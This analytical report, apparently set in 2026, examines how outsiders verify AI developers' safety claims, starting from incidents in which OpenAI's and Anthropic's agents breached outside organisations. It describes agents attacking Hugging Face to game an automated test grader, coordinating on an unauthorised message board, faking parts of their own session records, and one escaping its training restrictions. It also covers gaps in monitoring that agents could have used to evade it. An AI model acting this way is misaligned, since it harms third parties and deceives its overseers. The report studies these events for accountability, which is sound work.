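The dates for the breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The dates for the attack on Hugging Face come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's case. This report's only details on Google's case come from a brief mention in the Ukrainian outlet Bzh's *ШІ-агент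 OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* ("OpenAI's AI agent hacked an Australian government website"), which gives no dates for its discovery or disclosure.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Disclosure | Who disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June in San Francisco, 19 June in Australia | August, by the 12th | Government notified 10 September; public told 23 September | OpenAI to the agency; the prime minister to the public |
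| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Attack peaked 11–13 July | 20 July | Attack made public 16 July; OpenAI's role 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Evaluations dating back to April | After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Three companies (Google) | May | No date given | No date given | Not stated |

Bzh calls Google's case the first known of its kind, although the evaluations in which Anthropic's models breached real systems go back to April. Outsiders can easily get the order of events wrong when they depend on the developers to find and announce them.

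Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents.

Australian government systems failed to detect the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, so the harm was probably small. But small harms leave few traces, which makes outsiders even less likely to discover such cases on their own.

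### Late discovery and late disclosure

A company can be late to disclose what its agents have done because it does not know, or because it knows and has not told anyone. The dates distinguish these two delays in three of the four cases. In the Medicare case, the second delay ended when OpenAI told the government.

| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
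| Medicare portal | 43 to 54 days | 29 to 40 days |
| Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days after the peak | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Up to about four months | At most 9 days |

In all three cases, the developer took longer to discover the breach than to disclose it. A reporting deadline would shorten only the time between discovery and disclosure. Better monitoring would help developers discover breaches sooner. If OpenAI had been required to notify victims within three days of discovery, the Australian government would have known by 15 August, still about eight weeks after the breach.

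OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case is still hard to excuse. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon later conceded that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff did not see it for about 36 hours. The agency that runs Medicare briefed its minister's advisers on 17 September, and the minister's team told the prime minister's office two days later.

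OpenAI was only partly responsible for the last two weeks of public silence. An official at the agency wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Victims may want time for good reasons, such as to fix the weakness before others learn of it, but they may also be embarrassed. A rule that relies on victims to inform the public would therefore miss some cases.

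By that date, OpenAI had set targets for disclosing incidents. A ministerial employee, citing news reports, wrote that OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within 12. If OpenAI had applied the longer target to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, it would have published by 28 August. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready and how much investigation it needs, so outsiders cannot tell when the six or 12 days begin.

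Discovery can also fail when a company sees a warning and misreads it. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which Axios covered in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) ("OpenAI admitted having lost control of its autonomous AI agents"), the state alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that OpenAI took the activity for part of the test and carried on. If this is right, OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents about two weeks before the attack peaked.

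### How many incidents remain out of sight

California's complaint alleges at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, of which the company had publicly disclosed 27, about a third at most. No court has tested the allegations, but other sources also suggest that outsiders had seen only some of the incidents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Only OpenAI can see all of these cases, although each organisation knows about its own.

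OpenAI has continued to publish cases. On 25 September, it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). Three weeks later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, although it had taken months to discover or disclose them.

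These numbers do not show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than its rivals'. OpenAI has been searching about 50 petabytes of records with about 7,000 dedicated chips, and says the review costs more than $500,000 a day. A company that searches this thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not, even if their agents behave identically. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. Readers need to know how thoroughly Anthropic looked to judge how reassuring that is.

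Developers have an incentive not to search their records for incidents. One that searches and publishes what it finds can expect headlines and perhaps a lawsuit, while one that never looks can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the lawsuit singled out his company over a problem that every major developer had identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His objection is partly fair, but OpenAI does not deserve full credit for volunteering its results, because it began its broad review only after a company noticed that OpenAI's agents had attacked it.

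Legal powers do not guarantee that investigators get the information they seek. Bonta's office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has also opened an inquiry into several developers.

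### What METR and Redwood could confirm

Outsiders know more about the Hugging Face attack than about the other incidents because OpenAI let independent researchers examine it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

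The three researchers worked mainly from about 1,300 records of individual agents' sessions and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test, so they could fool it.

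OpenAI supplied all of this material, so the researchers had to check whether it was complete. The company selected the first batch of about 285 records by searching for signs of intrusion. It later provided an overlapping set of nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the session in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The test shows how an outsider can check a company's data without controlling it, though it would not reveal an omission that affected both the board and the session records.

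Wijk and colleagues also list weaknesses in their evidence. Agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the records. Because the records were long, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not be sure they would have caught one. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of the model.

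The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, a thorough investigation of such an incident would need the ability to run every model involved, complete session records or test environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the researchers had extensive records and spoke to nine staff members in some depth. But they could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and they had to request data from OpenAI's infrastructure instead of examining it directly.

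The agreed scope also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. It covered events only up to 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to its agents. The researchers can therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but not when OpenAI found out. OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding of the incident. This may well be true, but it is again OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July is the firmest outside evidence for any part of the timeline after the attack.

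OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The researchers could state whether a removal mattered to their conclusions, and they disclosed that OpenAI had removed some details about how it trained and used the research model. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral body with access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. That is a fair standard for deciding what happened and who was at fault. The report is still much stronger evidence than OpenAI's word alone, because the researchers drew their own conclusions from raw records.

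### Inside OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, in a pilot for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. CNA reported in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring. Nobody could have produced this estimate from outside. Even with inside access, the researchers could only narrow the ineligible share to between about 6% and 25%.

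METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system that agents could have used to avoid it. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

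Outsiders can conclude from the pilot that the monitoring had gaps in July. It is much harder to tell whether those gaps remain, because OpenAI was expanding the system during the review. A single inspection of a company's internal systems goes out of date quickly, so verifying a promise to keep agents under control requires repeated checks. In November, OpenAI announced access for four outside research groups, but Inc. Russia's *Новости* ("News") reports that the company kept the right to withhold some material.

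### The pauses as costly acts

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work at a cost to themselves.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. The two-week pause announced in August covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the separate hold on its largest planned run ended on 28 August.

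Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company did so after finding that its models had breached the three organisations.

OpenAI says its August pause carried out its promise to slow or stop when the risk becomes unacceptable. The pause is some evidence that the promise affects what OpenAI does. But the circumstances were unusually embarrassing, because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and the whole industry was watching. Another breach a week later could have harmed OpenAI far more than a two-week delay. A harder test would be whether OpenAI paused over a danger that only it knew about, shortly before a profitable release.

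The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent escaped its restrictions during training. OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing work on its most advanced models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI used teams of agents to search for weaknesses in its defences and fixed the ones they found.

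OpenAI counts this pause as 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, whereas California counts five in its complaint. Most of the difference comes from the starting point. Eleven days passed between the incident and the restart, but only five full days between the announcement and the restart. The remaining dispute is about how much OpenAI had stopped before it told the public, and only its internal records could settle that.

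OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, outsiders could reasonably have believed that the pause was still in force. They had no way to see whether training had stopped or resumed. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded OpenAI's remedies, and the pilot review examined the monitoring only as it stood on or before 21 July, so neither can confirm the dates of the pauses. Under present arrangements, a company that wanted to look careful could announce a pause and quietly continue training, and only its own staff would know. An embedded evaluator with access to training records could check fairly easily whether a pause had taken place.

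The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to confirm. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers can see whether the model is on sale, but not the test results or whether it was otherwise ready for release. OpenAI gives up revenue for as long as the model is not on sale. That is a considerable sacrifice for safety if the model was finished, but a much smaller one if it was already late or disappointing.

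## How trackers score companies and what they have found

Outsiders see little of a company's conduct, so several outside groups run trackers, which use what companies publish to record or score whether they keep their commitments. A tracker can save a journalist or legislator weeks of reading, but its builders must decide what to count, how to treat missing evidence and how to average the results. These decisions can affect a company's rank as much as its conduct does.

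### From a promise to a score

In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores this promise on three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it for their jobs. The researchers searched each company's public documents, gave 1 point for each indicator the documents showed it had met and 0 for the rest, and averaged the points. OpenAI received points for two of the three, so it scored 67% on weight security.

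They treated the other seven commitments in the same way, which produced 30 indicators and, for 16 signatories, 480 scores. Each indicator quotes the commitments directly, so it is hard for the companies to object that the researchers invented new demands. But some of the quoted words are too vague to score as written. For instance, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues decided that a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, though most of the others might have passed under a looser reading of "empower".

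The four researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. They started with each company's main documents, then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for more. Two of them scored every indicator independently, and all four discussed the disagreements.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If each had answered "yes" at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half. Before the discussion, they disagreed on an average of about seven of each company's 30 indicators, so a lead of one or two indicators means very little.

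### What the White House study found

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues report a different mean score in each version of their abstract: 53% in the preprint, 54% in the conference proceedings, and 52% on the conference website. The 53.3% in the results section is the most reliable figure because it matches the individual scores, which total 256 out of 480 points.

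The average score for weight security also differs between the abstract (17%) and the results (22.9%). The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the tables but is listed in the text among eleven companies with zero. The average is 22.9% if Palantir gets full marks and 16.7% if it gets zero. The text also states that no company received full marks, so 17% is probably the intended figure. Removing Palantir's three points would lower the overall mean only to 52.7%.

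Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%. However, Wang and colleagues gave half of the 16 companies all four points because those companies made no audio or image models. Without those 32 points, the overall mean would be 50%. All 16 companies also received a point for belonging to a forum on AI safety, whatever they did there, because all had joined a consortium run by the US government.

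The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores. Their mean was 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The members are among the largest developers, with more staff to write public documents, and membership itself helped companies earn the point for sharing information about risks, so the gap doesn't show that the forum made them more careful.

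Which company ranks first depends on whether the commitment to address society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer, counts as safety. Anthropic scored zero on it, while OpenAI met two of its three indicators. Without it, Anthropic leads with 24 of 27 points (89%) and OpenAI has 23 (85%). Rankings also depend on the method of averaging. Google scores higher than Microsoft when every indicator counts equally, but falls behind, 72% to 74%, when every commitment counts equally. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for outsiders who report flaws have two, so counting indicators equally gives reporting three and a half times as much weight.

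### When silence counts as failure

According to its public documents, a hypothetical company called Cedar meets 18 of the 30 indicators and fails 4. The documents don't cover the other 8. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, Cedar scores 60%. If it meets all 8 undisclosed indicators, its true compliance is 26 out of 30, or 87%. But if 3 of its 18 claims of compliance are false and it meets none of the undisclosed indicators, its true compliance is 50%.

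Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. They defend their rule by arguing that the promises were public and prominent, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that a company can control its score by deciding what to publish.

The rule has another advantage, which becomes clear if Cedar removes the documents that reveal its 4 failures.

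| How the tracker treats silence | Cedar's score | Score after Cedar hides its failures |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 18/30 = 60% | 18/30 = 60% |
| As half a point | 22/30 = 73% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Left out of the calculation | 18/22 = 82% | 18/18 = 100% |

The strict rule is the only one under which Cedar gains nothing by hiding its failures. It doesn't reward honesty either, since a company scores zero for a failure whether it admits it or conceals it.

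The rule of scoring a company zero when it publishes nothing reflects what companies actually do well for some promises and badly for others. Suppose half of all companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, and 98% of those advertise it, since a secret reward would attract nobody. A company that publishes nothing about rewards then has only about a 2% chance of offering them, so a score of zero is nearly always right. Now suppose half of all companies protect their weights well, but only 30% of those describe how. A company that publishes nothing about this still has a 41% chance of being well protected, so a score of zero is often wrong.

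The average of 17% for weight security therefore mainly measures how much companies publish, and is weak evidence about how easily someone could steal their models. Wang and colleagues point out that full openness about security could undermine it. But they also note that at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping a thief.

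### Scoring the promise itself

A company can also raise its compliance score by promising less. If it makes ten promises and keeps eight, it scores 80%. If it then deletes the two it broke, it scores 100% without changing what it does. Because companies have revised their promises in recent years, readers need to know how strong a promise is as well as whether the company has kept it.

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, scores companies' safety commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more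 reviewed the results. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score only 51% if it copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve. This is because on many criteria no company had written anything close to the standard. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

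This study scores companies on their written frameworks, so a company can score well and still ignore its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, although xAI had promised to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can check the published reasons for G42's score, but ideally someone who had not helped write the framework would have scored it.

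The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% does not reflect the February 2026 removal of the promise to pause. SaferAI has since updated the ratings on its website, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, combined both approaches in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. In February 2025, just after the deadline for safety frameworks, it checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework and assessed its quality. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, B−, and six companies received an F. By December, there were twenty signatories, and twelve had published frameworks, according to METR, which compares the documents without grading them.

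The Midas Project also keeps Watchtower, a record of policy changes and apparent violations. The clearest case in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project in 2026, concerns xAI. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger when a model acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

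This case is unusually easy to judge because xAI had published a number. Watchtower's claim against OpenAI is harder to judge. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at cyberattacks, which Gallagher argues should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguous and required these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project has also made a legal complaint about this. A running record like Watchtower can show which promise a company changed or missed, but it provides no average, so it is hard to use for comparing companies.

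### Grading safety as a whole

The Future of Life Institute, whose largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, publishes the broadest current tracker, the *AI Safety Index*, and intends to release two editions a year. The fourth edition (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. The institute collected public evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

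| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI fell from C+ in the winter edition to C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. xAI missed a D− by 0.05. A company's grade could also change even if its conduct did not, because since the winter the institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new expert had joined the panel.

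Expert judgement has advantages over a checklist. An expert can see that a long document contains little of substance, and can give a serious failure more weight than a missing web page. But the panel has no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether every expert gave OpenAI a C or some gave it a B and others a D. Outsiders can check the White House study and SaferAI's scores much more closely.

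The index also measures more than whether companies keep their promises. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company could do badly on both without breaking a promise. Including these indicators is reasonable given how the institute understands safety, but it makes the overall grade an unreliable measure of whether companies keep their promises.

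The institute openly acknowledges that it depends on what companies disclose. It assumes their official reports are truthful because it cannot verify them, and it does not grade investment in protecting model weights. Agents from Anthropic and Google had breached other organisations' systems by the index's cut-off date, but Anthropic disclosed its cases only after the index was published, so the experts could not consider them when grading its record on serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face came after the cut-off, so OpenAI's first place in risk assessment does not reflect it either.

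### Asking the companies and counting disclosures

Journalists and researchers can also question the companies. For an *MIT Technology Review* article in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments how they had carried them out. All but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information and public reporting. In 2025, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, used a questionnaire in its review of technology companies' pledge to combat deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections.

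Questionnaires can reveal facts that companies have not published, but they also let each company choose its best examples, which the journalist usually cannot check. Wang and colleagues used only public documents and reached much the same conclusions as Heikkilä. This agreement makes both more credible, although both still relied on the companies' own accounts.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies only on what they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover how developers build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The mean score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, but it fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, which revised the questions and added companies. A company fails an indicator if it has not published the relevant information, so scorers rarely have to interpret silence. However, a company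 can get a high score by describing poor safety practices in detail.

The trackers discussed so far contain little about agent restrictions. Of the 30 White House indicators, only the one on the range of risks that red-teaming should cover touches on agents. A change like Claude Code's switch to auto mode would not affect a company's score on any of them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, is more relevant because it examines 30 individual agents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. The index documents what developers disclose but does not rank the developers.

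| Tracker | What it measures | Latest edition or update | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House study (Wang and colleagues) | Public evidence that companies kept their 2023 promises | 2025, a single study | Mean 53.3% |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker (The Midas Project) | Publication and quality of safety frameworks | Report of February 2025 | Best grade B−, six Fs |
| Watchtower (The Midas Project) | Policy changes and apparent violations | Active in 2026 | Individual cases, no average |
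| SaferAI | Strength of the written frameworks | Ratings updated July 2026 | 8% to 34% in the study of twelve companies |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Safety practices in general | July 2026 | C+ to F |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure about models | December 2025 | Mean about 40 out of 100 |
| AI Agent Index | Disclosure about agents | February 2026 | 25 of 30 agents without published internal safety results |

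When the Future of Life Institute listed researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, in July 2026, it had not changed since September 2025. The institute still used the scorecard's list of safety research, but had to add newer work itself. An outdated scorecard can mislead readers who do not notice the date, because a company may have rewritten its framework after the last update.

### Why Meta ranks both above and below Google

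Trackers agree fairly well that Anthropic and OpenAI do better than most of their rivals. They disagree about Meta and Google.

| Tracker | Google or Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| White House study | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| SaferAI | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes in more detail how a disaster could happen and how the company will monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework contains more phrases that leave the decision to the company. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute also count safety research and published test results, and Google DeepMind has more of both.

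These results can all be right, because a company may write a good framework and do little safety research, or the reverse. The one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study is too small to matter, given how much judgement goes into each score. The large gap at AI Lab Watch is more informative, but that score depends partly on how many papers a company publishes, so it is weak evidence of whether Meta will keep its promises about dangerous models.

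Trackers can disagree even on whether a company has published a framework. In February 2025, when xAI had released only a draft, The Midas Project counted Meta and xAI among the companies that had fallen short. Stelling and colleagues later counted both as having fulfilled their promise to publish. xAI published its full version in August 2025, six months late, so part of the disagreement is about whether a late document counts.

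### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's best-known lapse also involved lateness. On 25 March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. The news site TechCrunch reported the omission in early April. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, replied that Google regarded the release as experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

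Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a longer one later that month. In an August open letter, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Google's defence depends heavily on the word "experimental". The model may well have been unfinished, but the public was already using it, and people face the same risks whatever a company calls a release. If the label were enough to postpone a safety report, a company could postpone it indefinitely. The evidence supports the charge that Google published its report late, but nobody has shown that it skipped the tests, and the evidence does not establish whether the model was unsafe.

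Most scoring methods would miss this lapse. Wang and colleagues gave Google a point for reporting safety evaluations, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. A researcher who repeated the scoring in May 2025 would probably have given Google the point again, because the card was online by then. A yes-or-no indicator checked once a year cannot distinguish a report published on the day of release from one published three weeks later. Recording the number of days between release and publication would solve this with almost no extra work.

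Gallagher reports a similar dispute in February 2026, after Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance, so the Midas Project asked whether the company had published any. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that its existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests confirming that the model was safe to launch.

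A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on this newer model all along. The timing and the jump in performance make that plausible, but only Google knows for certain. If the further tests took place as the spokesperson said, Google again failed to publish the results.

### Whether scores change conduct

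Stelling and colleagues hope that public scores will push companies to improve, because a good reputation helps them hire staff and deal with regulators. The best evidence that scores can do this comes from disclosure. For the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers asked developers to submit reports on their own practices. On average, each developer revealed previously unpublished information on about 17 of the 100 indicators. The companies published these facts after the researchers specifically asked for them, so the request probably caused most of the change.

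The Future of Life Institute has had some similar success. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. Five companies also responded in 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

Evidence that a score has made a company safer is much weaker. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index between the winter and summer editions, after publishing a more detailed framework. But legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching, and several other companies also published fuller frameworks. Meta may have acted because of the law, the index, both or neither. xAI likewise published its framework after criticism from the Midas Project, but also after a deadline it had set itself.

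Press reports sometimes have a more visible effect than grades. According to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, OpenAI was the only assessed company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company. Executives probably feel more pressure from a specific, embarrassing document than from a grade of C.

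The pause commitments are evidence against the index having a strong effect. The institute had published three editions by the end of 2025. By the fourth edition, its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also described this retreat. Anthropic still ranked first. A ranking compares companies with each other, so if the leading companies all weaken the same promise, they can all keep their places. They might have retreated further without the index, but nobody has data on that.

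A bad grade, like the penalties for Alder and Birch, matters only if customers, investors or governments act on it. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen (2024) of an older index that rates technology companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed companies and campaigners and found that the index had given social movements clear, newsworthy information. Campaigners can use such information to pressure companies, but the finding does not show that the companies changed what they did.

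A tracker could test whether publishing its grades influences companies. It could privately grade every company on all its indicators, publish the grades for a randomly chosen half of the indicators, and compare the two halves a year later. If companies improved more on the published half, the publicity would be the likely reason. The tracker would still need evidence from inside the companies, because they might only have become better at writing the documents that trackers read.

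## Outside auditors and the 2026 White House accord

Trackers mostly have to trust a company's documents, but an auditor with access to its records and staff could check whether those documents are true. Six AI companies promised to bring in such auditors when they signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026.

### What the six companies signed

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then describes four "layers of controls and audits". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out all four.

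Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", the part that most directly concerns agents. They apply during training as well as deployment, so they cover unreleased models too.

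The rest of the accord is about checking these controls. An internal team makes sure that they work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" separately assesses whether they work. An independent board committee receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and oversees the fixes.

Suppose a monitor is meant to raise an alert whenever an agent in training contacts an outside server, but it misses one type of connection. If the engineers, the internal team and the external auditor each have an independent 30% chance of overlooking the gap, all three will overlook it only 2.7% of the time. If all three rely on the same logs, which do not record that type of connection, the chance that they all miss it could be close to 30%. Adding an auditor therefore helps much more if the auditor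 can collect its own evidence.

The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs its monitoring to cover 80% of its agents' activity and it does, the company could pass, because the four points do not require the auditor to judge whether 80% is enough.

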